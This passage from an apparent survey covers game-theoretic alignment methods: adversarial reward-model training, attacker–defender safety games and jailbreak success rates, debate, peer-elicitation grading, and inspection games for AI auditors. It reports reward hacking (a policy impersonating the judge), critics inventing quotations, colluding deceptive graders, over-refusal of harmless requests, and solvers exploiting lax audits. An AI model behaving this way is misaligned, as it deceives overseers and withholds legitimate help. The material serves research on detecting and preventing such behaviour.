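| Swaps for plausible words | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the model's weakness to them but did little against word swaps, and training on swaps did little against inserted sentences. The combined version did best overall, but swapping in plausible words still fooled it almost every time. The attacks could make up to 512 edits and try 256 candidates at each step, so these rates don't mean that a few typos would fool the model. Combined training did make attacks harder, raising the average number of typos and moved words needed from 98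 to 276 if failed attacks count as 512 edits.

The gains were smaller when the researchers used the reward models for RLHF. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and with one that had the combined training, then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the resulting policies. With the larger of two KL penalties, Gemini preferred the policy from the more robust reward model 46.1% of the time and the other policy 39.9% of the time; the rest were ties. With the smaller penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences are statistically significant. The policies from the robust reward models also drifted less from the reference model, as expected if they exploited fewer reward model errors.

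### Adversaries that write prompts

Ordinary RLHF uses a fixed collection of prompts, which may miss the ones the model answers badly. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) train one model to write prompts that expose another model's weaknesses. The other model learns to answer those prompts better, according to a reward model, and the process repeats. They prove that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium under mild assumptions.

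*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. At equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt from the attacker safely, because the attacker would otherwise gain by switching to a prompt that drew an unsafe answer. This guarantee assumes that each prompt has a safe answer, with safety measured by a reward model. In experiments, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%.

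Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared model and the zero-sum payoffs. A model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe, so their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. The attacker rephrases a harmful or harmless request without changing its intent. The defender sees only the new wording. It should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject.

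In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, so its easiest strategy may be a prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker specifically for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The table shows simple payoffs for a harmful request.

| Defender's response | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff, zero-sum | Attacker's payoff, AdvGame |
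|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker earns the same payoff from harmful help and gibberish, while the AdvGame attacker gains only from harmful help. AdvGame's two payoffs sum to 1 in the first two rows and 0 in the third, so the game is not zero-sum. For a harmless request, the attacker earns its payoff when the defender deflects.

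In real training, a language model judge determines the payoffs. Paulus and colleagues have it compare two responses instead of scoring each one, because AI judges give inconsistent scores but are better at choosing between two answers. To train the attacker, the judge compares two rephrased prompts by the responses they produced. A prompt that changes the meaning of the original request automatically loses to one that keeps it.

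According to the paper, the game has a unique Nash equilibrium because the defender has one best way to answer each prompt, whatever the attacker does. The attacker would then matter only because training is finite and the attacker directs it towards difficult prompts. But this assumes that the defender can tell from a prompt whether the underlying request is harmful. If harmful and harmless requests can have the same wording, the best answer depends on how often each occurs. An attacker that disguises many harmful requests then pushes the defender towards refusing harmless ones.

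### Safety, usefulness and refusals

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared the trained versions with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. They used HarmBench and WildJailbreak to test whether prepared attacks produce harmful answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests that resemble attacks. They measured general usefulness with Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge.

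| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
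| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame made both models much safer and improved their Arena-Hard scores. However, the Llama model refused 30% of the harmless requests on WildJailbreak, up from about 1%. But on XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share it answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. WildJailbreak's harmless requests resemble attacks more closely, so the defender may be unable to tell them apart from disguised harmful requests.

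To find out how much of the improvement comes from the adversary, the researchers retrained the Qwen defender, changing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3 |
| Attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of recent models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6 |

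AdvGame achieved most of its safety gain even when the attacker learned only to produce prompts in the right format, without getting better at attacking. On WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful answers fell by 53 points with this attacker and by 61 with one that kept learning. Using a comparison judge and averaging each model's recent versions mattered more than the attacker's continued learning. The averaged models write the prompts and responses used for training, which keeps either model from changing too much in response to the other's latest update. Nash-MD uses a similar idea. A version of AdvGame that used scores and a different training algorithm, GRPO, was erratic and ended up less safe, though the researchers say better tuning might help.

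### Attacks that training did not produce

A minimax guarantee covers only the opponents that the game allows. AdvGame's attacker has a KL penalty that keeps its prompts readable, so the defender never trains on unreadable ones. Paulus and colleagues tested the trained models against attacks that adapt to the target model. Against Qwen, the success rates of PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%, respectively. GCG uses the model's internals to build strings that look like nonsense, and its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%. The defender can also remain vulnerable to readable attacks. On DAN, a set of known jailbreak prompts, the Llama defender's rate of harmful answers fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

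The opponent's strength is another limit. Most of the policies and adversaries in these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and an attacker of that size may miss weaknesses that a frontier model or a patient person would find. Safety training can also weaken the attacker. The ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so the researchers used a copy that others had modified to remove the refusals.

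Most of these results also depend on AI judges. AdvGame used different judges for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the defender only learned one judge's quirks. But two AI judges can make the same mistakes, and in the Adv-RM experiments Llama 405B judged 24% of attacks successful, while people judged 83% successful. A judge that missed a trained defender's failures in the same way would count them as safe answers. NVIDIA researchers helped develop Adv-RM and Meta researchers helped develop AdvGame, but neither paper reports using its method to train a model that the company released.

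## Can models that debate or grade one another supply truthful feedback?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge the policy's responses, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A program can check a maths answer against a known result, but a research plan or a summary of a long document may have no reference answer, which leaves the judge's assessment as the only signal. If the judge is weaker than the policy, as when an older model supervises a newer one, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

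Researchers have tried two kinds of game to make models' feedback more truthful. In a debate, one model argues against another's answer in front of a judge. In peer elicitation, several models grade the same answers, and a formula rewards each model according to how much information its grades give about the others' grades.

### A debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that a person can't judge directly. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. In many later versions, a generator model gives an answer and a critic model argues against it. If the judge accepts the answer with probability $r$, the generator's payoff is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$, so the game is effectively zero-sum.

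Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the generator gives a wrong number for the primes below a million. It must also give a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to the total, so at least one is wrong, and the critic points to it. The generator then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. As far as anyone knows, a judge who only checks a proposed answer directly can handle a much smaller class of problems.

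"AI Safety via Debate" rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it treats as an empirical question. If the claim holds, the hope is that both models tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject wrong answers with probability $a$ and right answers with probability $b$. A right answer's chance of winning is then $a - b$ higher than a wrong one's. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, right answers win 70% of the time and wrong ones 20%. If the critic becomes better at attacking every answer, $a$ and $b$ both approach 1 and the gap closes, so the generator learns nothing once the critic always wins.

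### What has to hold for honesty to win

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) separates the choice of an answer from the argument that follows. If both debaters argue as well as possible, each pair of answers leads to a fixed expected payoff. Choosing an answer is then a simple game with those payoffs, and debate produces true answers only if true answers are the best choices in that game. Whether they are depends on how the judge responds to arguments as well as on the debaters' skill.

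The debaters' computing power matters too. In the prime-counting example, the critic must know which half of the range has the wrong count. In 2020, Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a generator could break a false claim into, say, 100 plausible steps, with a single false step that nobody can find. A critic that has to name the false step would have a 1% chance of guessing it.

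*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computation, but only for a narrower class of problems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the second model estimates the probability that each step is true, rather than having to find the false step. The first model then chooses a step whose estimate it thinks is wrong, and that step is examined more closely. The guarantee covers most questions but not all.

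*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to individual questions. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. The generator says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the generator has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it listed as support. A critic that picks one of the listed papers at random has a 25% chance of finding a misdescribed one, and ten picks find at least one 94% of the time.

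If the generator instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one error could reverse the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets the critic win by showing that the argument is too fragile. With this rule, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each side whatever the other does. The rule also leaves the critic much less to check. If each paper's correctness depends on another list of 99 items, and each of those on another, there are about 970,000 items at the lowest level. The critic finds a false one with probability at least 1/64 per debate, so a few hundred debates are enough.

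The rule against fragile arguments excludes some sound ones. A proof with 100 necessary steps is as fragile as an argument can be, because it fails if any step is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a black box that answers questions.

Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long passages. The models ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or saying nothing informative. They had only 1 billion parameters each, so larger models might do better, but Guan and Hou attribute the failure mainly to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can learn.

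### Debate as a training signal

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debate training made a judge about four percentage points more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also improves the answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that but soon overtook it. Debate training didn't use the answer key, so the researchers could use the key to measure reward hacking.

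The policy acted as both generator and critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with both ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only the answer, and training on the answer key.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
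| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key. Its stability after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer without an answer key doesn't know when to stop training. Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, the policy was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of responses. Accuracy under debate stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

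The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking. Another experiment suggests the debate itself also helped. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the generator could reply to the critique, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable without debate.

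The critic can also win by misleading the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. In terms of the simple example above, both $a$ and $b$ had come close to 1. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the generator's answer. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't prevent unfair criticism, because the critic was rewarded only when the generator lost.

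Rewarding the critic for the truth does not easily solve the problem. The researchers used the answer key to train two critics. One learned to classify answers reasonably well, but the other, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved slowly. A critic may therefore recognise an error and still fail to persuade the judge. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than RLAIF, although comparison judges had made AdvGame's models safer.

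*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge, without training either model. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three, debate improved the judge's score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points over letting only the generator argue. The critics in those pairs were better than their judges at classifying answers, and the judges checked what the critics said. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge often summarised its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before training, a developer can use tasks with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

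### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

A *prover-verifier game* rewards a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. In a 2024 version by Kirchner and colleagues, a small verifier learns to recognise correct solutions. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that fool the verifier. As the verifier learns from the sneaky prover's misleading solutions, the helpful prover has to show its reasoning more clearly.

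Elasky and colleagues note that this game is designed to produce readable reasoning more than true conclusions. Training the verifier also requires known answers, so the game can help on questions without an answer key only if the clearer style carries over to them.

### Paying models for informative grades

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game without a judge. A generator answers questions, and several other models, called discriminators, mark each answer right or wrong. As in peer prediction for human raters, each discriminator's reward depends on the others' marks.

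The rule divides a batch of answers into two halves. For each pair of discriminators and each half, it counts the four possible combinations of marks and computes the determinant

$$D = n_{\text{RR}}\,n_{\text{WW}} - n_{\text{RW}}\,n_{\text{WR}},$$

where $n_{\text{RW}}$, for example, is the number of answers that the first discriminator marked right and the second marked wrong. The payment from that pair is the product of the two determinants, and a discriminator's total is the sum over its peers.

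For example, suppose two discriminators mark 20 answers, split into two halves of ten with the same counts in each. When both discriminators are honest, they agree on eight of the ten answers in each half.

| Marks | $n_{\text{RR}}$ | $n_{\text{RW}}$ | $n_{\text{WR}}$ | $n_{\text{WW}}$ | $D$ | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 225 |
| First always says "right", second honest | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
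| Both always say "right" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First reverses every mark, second honest | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −15 | 225 |
| Both mark long answers right, short ones wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 625 |

Like the bonus for human raters that subtracts chance agreement, this rule gives no reward to a discriminator that always gives the same mark, because such marks carry no information about the other discriminator's marks.

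The same reasoning covers partial dishonesty. Suppose a discriminator says "right" with probability $s$ when it thinks an answer is right and $t$ when it thinks the answer is wrong. On average, this multiplies each determinant by $s - t$ and the payment by $(s-t)^2$. An honest discriminator has $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, so it gets the full payment. If it also says "right" for half the answers it thinks are wrong, it gets a quarter of that. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives the general principle of paying for a measure of shared information that can't increase when someone distorts a report.

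Chen and colleagues tested the game with three discriminators of about 7 billion parameters. They left the models' weights unchanged and used the game's rewards to adjust each discriminator's probabilities over ten rounds. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions from two school science tests (ARC), a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA).

| Test | Majority vote before | Best discriminator before | Majority vote after |
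|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.2% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.7% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 9.2% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The majority vote improved by 8 to 20 points, but much of that came from weak discriminators catching up with the best one. The gain over the best discriminator alone was 1 to 8 points. The final result on GPQA is still worse than guessing, since its questions have four options. No baseline uses several discriminators rewarded for plain agreement, so it is unclear how much the determinant contributed.

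Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did use peer prediction to train a model's weights. A small *expert* model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after it reads another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

$$\log P(\text{first answer} \mid \text{second answer}) - \log P(\text{first answer}).$$

If reading the second answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, its author scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the author scores −0.69. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is correct.

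The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used DPO to train it on pairs of answers with high and low peer scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge. However, only one of the four participants that supplied the answers was told to deceive, so most were honest.

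A larger expert isn't necessarily better. In another test, the correlation between peer scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert on tasks with known answers, but that expert may not work as well on other tasks, because results varied by subject. Average scores tracked accuracy fairly well in science and maths (a correlation of 0.66), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and inversely in general knowledge (−0.56).

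### When the graders make the same mistake

Shared shortcuts are as much of a problem here as with human raters. Two discriminators that judge answers by length earn almost three times as much as two honest ones (last row of the discriminators' payment table). The proof rules this out by assuming that each discriminator's marks depend only on its own judgement of correctness. Shared errors have a similar effect without any dishonesty, because discriminators that all believe the same myth earn more by reporting it than by correcting it.

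Chen and colleagues assume the discriminators' errors are independent once the correct answer is known, because the models run separately. But separate models can learn the same errors from similar training text. Two of the three discriminators belong to the Qwen family, and one is the same model as the generator.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method only rewards answers that resemble the majority's. Small experts could still distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones in a test with different model families and in another with equal numbers of each kind. The method handled collusion less well. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher whenever they made up at least half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three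 of the four were deceptive.

Like peer prediction for human raters, the game also has two unwanted equilibria, one in which nobody's marks are informative and one in which everybody reverses their marks. Chen and colleagues prove convergence to a single truthful equilibrium, but this result can hold only if training starts close enough to honesty. They keep the discriminators close to a truthful starting policy, which requires models that are already fairly honest.

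In debate, the generator and critic can't both gain from a secret agreement, because their payoffs always add up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the players may collude in a general-sum game such as the one between a solver and an auditor. Debate is still vulnerable to shared errors, because a critic can't point out a mistake that it would make itself. This is a particular risk when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

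### Opposed interests or payment rules

Suppose every model but one accepts a wrong answer. In a debate, the dissenting model can win as the critic if it explains the error clearly enough for the judge to see it. Under peer scoring, reporting the error usually lowers that model's reward because its grade differs from the others'. Debate therefore works better when a single model may catch an error the others miss.

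Debate depends much more on the judge, who has to tell a real flaw from an invented one. The determinant rule uses only the marks, so there is no judge to persuade, but it needs a batch of similar questions and peers whose errors differ. It therefore suits large sets of short factual answers better than a single research plan, where a critic can at least point to a particular weakness.

Both methods require more computation than asking one judge. Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours of GPU time with two participants and one expert, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge scoring one model. Kenton and colleagues' debate training took more steps to reach its peak than RLAIF did. They consider the most important open question to be whether the benefits carry over to tasks without verifiable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound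 argument from a merely plausible one.

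## How can an AI auditor be kept auditing?

A critic or discriminator that checks every answer needs a lot of computation, so a developer may want an auditor that checks only some of them. But if the developer rewards the auditor for finding errors, the auditor gets less reward as errors become rarer. It may then stop checking, and the policy can go back to giving bad answers unnoticed.

Agarwal and colleagues study this problem with their game between a solver and an auditor. The game combines the two families of models, because a principal sets the rewards of two players with conflicting interests. The auditor keeps learning alongside the solver, whereas Adversarial Reward Auditing freezes its auditor before training the final policy.

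### Two incentive margins

Suppose the solver gives a good answer with probability $a$ and a bad one otherwise. The auditor inspects an answer with probability $q$, without knowing beforehand whether it is good. In the simplest version, an inspection always reveals whether the answer is good.

The solver earns $r_A$ if its answer is good or if nobody inspects it, and $r_M$ if an inspection catches a bad answer. A bad answer also brings a gain $g$, which stands for whatever earlier training made attractive about it. For example, RLHF may have rewarded the solver for being persuasive even when it was wrong. The solver's average payoff is

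$$a\,r_A + (1-a)\big[(1-q)\,r_A + q\,r_M + g\big] = \text{constant} + a\,\big[q\,(r_A - r_M) - g\big].$$

The last bracket is the solver's incentive margin. Training makes good answers more common when this margin is positive and less common when it is negative.

The auditor earns $s$ for catching a bad answer, pays $c$ for every inspection, and loses a further $f$ if the answer turns out to be good. Its average payoff is

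$$q\,\big[(1-a)\,s - a f - c\big],$$

and the bracket is the auditor's margin.

If the auditor inspected everything, the solver would always give good answers, and inspecting would be a waste. If the auditor inspected nothing, the solver would always give bad answers, and inspecting would pay. So in equilibrium both must randomise, which they do only when both margins are zero:

$$q^* = \frac{g}{r_A - r_M}, \qquad a^* = \frac{s - c}{s + f}.$$

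Suppose the solver gets 1 for an answer that passes and −1 for one that is caught, and gains an extra 0.5 from misbehaving. The auditor gets 1 for a catch, loses 0.2 for each inspection, and loses another 0.6 for a false alarm. At equilibrium, the auditor inspects 0.5/2 = 25% of the answers, and 0.8/1.6 = 50% of the answers are good.

### Why a heavier penalty doesn't help

A developer who finds half the answers bad might well increase the penalty for getting caught. The table compares the equilibrium effect of doing this with the effects of changing the auditor's rewards.

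| Change | Answers inspected | Good answers | Bad answers that nobody inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Solver's penalty from −1 to −3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43.8% |
| False-alarm cost from 0.6 to 0.2 | 25% | 67% | 25% |
| Catch reward from 1 to 2 | 25% | 69% | 23% |

The heavier penalty halves the number of inspections and leaves the share of good answers unchanged, so more bad answers get through. The solver's penalty appears only in the solver's margin, and setting that margin to zero determines the inspection rate. The share of good answers depends on the auditor's rewards.

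Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, found this result in a game between criminals and the police, and concluded that a government has to change the police's payoffs to reduce crime. Agarwal and colleagues credit their formula to this literature on *inspection games*, which began with work on arms control in the 1960s.

Raising the auditor's reward has its own limit. To get bad answers down to 1% in the example, the catch reward would have to be about 79. But some answers are bad even when the solver does its best, and whoever settles the question after an inspection sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that for these reasons 5% of a well-behaved solver's answers are judged bad. Once the catch reward exceeds 15.4, the auditor profits from inspecting every answer, even if the solver behaves well. The solver then does behave well, but the developer pays for inspecting every answer,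 which it hoped to avoid.

### What people and learning systems do

The equilibrium assumes that each side responds precisely to the other's incentives. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 people, half of whom could steal from one another and half of whom could pay to inspect them. A theft brought 5 points, and the penalty for getting caught was either 6 or 25 points. In equilibrium, the heavier penalty should cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. In the experiment, it reduced both, but inspections fell by less than predicted.

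In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) found that higher rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted, but inspectors also responded to their own incentives by inspecting more, which the equilibrium rules out. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) questioned the model itself. He broke down its payoffs, based them on empirical studies, and found that harsher punishment could affect offending.

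A model in training also reacts to its own reward first. If the developer changes the penalty from −1 to −3 while the auditor is still inspecting 25% of answers, the solver's margin jumps from 0 to 0.5 and good answers become more common. That makes the auditor's margin negative, so inspections fall. Once they drop below 12.5%, bad answers become more common again, and eventually so do inspections. This cycle can continue without the two models settling.

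Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, analyse such cycles for large populations of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. In the notation used here, the log-odds of good behaviour change in proportion to the solver's margin:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{a}{1-a} \;\propto\; q\,(r_A - r_M) - g.$$

Over a full cycle the log-odds return to their starting values, so the margin averages zero. The average inspection rate is therefore still $g/(r_A - r_M)$. By the same reasoning, the average share of good answers is still $a^*$, and a heavier penalty does not change it.

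In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies for good, because nobody is left to copy it. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that crime was then most likely to survive at intermediate penalties, and more likely to die out if penalties were either very heavy or only slightly larger than the gain from crime. When there were very few inspectors, the penalty stopped mattering and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime was rare, the inspectors stopped inspecting before it could spread, and eventually everyone became a criminal.

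Their simulations model people who imitate each other, so they can't predict what happens to a language model. But a trained auditor can get stuck in a similar way. If it almost never inspects anything, training has almost no inspections to reward, even after bad answers become common again. An auditor that starts out with a well-behaved solver is particularly at risk.

### Committing to inspections

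The paradox depends on the inspector being free to ease off when violations become rare. An inspector who announces a rate and has to keep to it is the leader in a Stackelberg game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this idea as a natural fit for inspection problems. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the leader commits to the same inspection rate as in the ordinary equilibrium, but the other side complies fully instead of part of the time.

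In the example, if the developer commits to inspecting 26% of answers, the solver's expected loss from misbehaving (0.52) exceeds its gain (0.5), so it always gives good answers. With a penalty of −3, inspecting 13% is enough. Heavier penalties therefore do help, because they let the developer get the same behaviour with fewer inspections.

The inspection rate has to be set in advance by someone who prefers good answers, and an auditor rewarded for catching misbehavior benefits from bad ones. If that auditor set the rate, it would inspect just under 25% of answers, because the solver would then always misbehave and the auditor would earn almost 0.2 per answer. At 26%, the solver would give only good answers and the auditor would lose about 0.2 per answer.

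von Stengel also studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period. The other side can count the inspections, and it complies for as long as any remain, then violates at every opportunity. A developer with a fixed audit budget should therefore avoid letting the solver learn when the budget has run out.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to build such a commitment into training:

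1. The solver submits an answer or abstains.
2. The auditor flags the answer or lets it pass.
3. A judge, which could be a person or a debate, reviews every flagged answer and a random share $\rho$ of the others.

The judge reviews some unflagged answers, and neither model can predict which ones. When a review exposes an error the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so leaving an answer unflagged is no longer safe for the auditor.

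Suppose the judge is always right and reviews 5% of unflagged answers. Even if the auditor never flags anything, the solver is better off behaving well as long as $0.05\,(r_A - r_M) > 0.5$, which requires a gap of more than 10 between the two rewards. That large penalty would apply to only one bad answer in 20, so the training signal would be noisy. With an unreliable judge, the protection can fail altogether, because an auditor that flagged good answers more often than bad ones could cause good answers to be penalised more often than bad ones.

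They haven't tested this protocol or worked out its equilibrium. They compare it with a 2012 result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation for the monitor to find. Golden questions for human raters use the same idea. In the example with a catch reward of 10, planting errors in about 8% of the answers would keep the auditor inspecting even if the solver never made a mistake of its own.

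### Rewards that change during training

In their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues try to keep the auditor active by changing the rewards. The best rewards may depend on the stage of training. A reward that teaches the auditor to find errors when they are common may give it no reason to look once the solver has improved, and the solver's temptation $g$ can change too. The formulas are also of limited use for setting the reward values, because training may cycle instead of reaching the equilibrium. The principal therefore tries different rewards, lets both models adapt, and measures the outcome.

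Each round has four steps:

1. A controller picks one of eight reward profiles, which are complete lists of rewards and penalties for both models.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor is frozen, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver is frozen.
3. The developer tests the pair on problems kept out of training and scores the results by what the principal values.
4. The controller updates its estimate of how good that profile is.

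The controller uses *Thompson sampling*. It keeps an average score for each profile, adds random noise that is larger for profiles it has tried less recently, and picks the profile with the highest total. Old results count for less than new ones because the models keep changing.

The principal again values a correct answer at 1, a caught error at 0.5 and a missed error at −1, and now values an abstention at 0.1.

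Changing the rewards too often seems to hurt. With total training held about constant, 40 long rounds gave better results than 80, and 160 short rounds gave worse ones. Each setting was run only once, but it makes sense that a controller learns little about a profile if the models haven't had time to adapt to it.

### The coding experiment

Both players were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the program, then either abstained or wrote one test that a correct program would pass and the solver's would fail. The developer had a full set of tests for every problem, so it always knew whether a program was right.

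Agarwal and colleagues compared the adaptive rewards with three baselines. The fixed-binary baseline trained both models on rewards of 0 or 1. The fixed-default baseline used one of the eight profiles throughout. The third baseline trained only the solver. The table shows the share of all problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program. LiveCodeBench is a separate set of programming-contest problems.

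| Training | Held-out problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |
| Fixed binary | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Fixed default | 59.8% | – |
| Solver only | 62.2% | – |

The adaptive version more than halved the share of wrong programs on the held-out problems, while the baselines hardly changed it. These differences are far too large to come from the choice of test problems. But each method was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

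Most of the improvement came from the solver learning to recognise problems it couldn't solve and abstaining on them. When the researchers stopped the final solver from abstaining, 58% of its programs on the held-out problems were wrong, not much better than the 61.9% before training. On LiveCodeBench 85% were wrong, no better than the original model's rate.

The solver mostly abstained on problems it would have gotten wrong. When forced to answer the held-out problems it had abstained on, it got 86% wrong, and on LiveCodeBench it got 99% wrong. This selectivity is more impressive than a low rate of wrong answers, which a model can easily achieve by refusing to answer. In another run, the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a fixed reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It submitted wrong programs for only 1% of the held-out problems, but it abstained on 97.5% and solved 1.5%.

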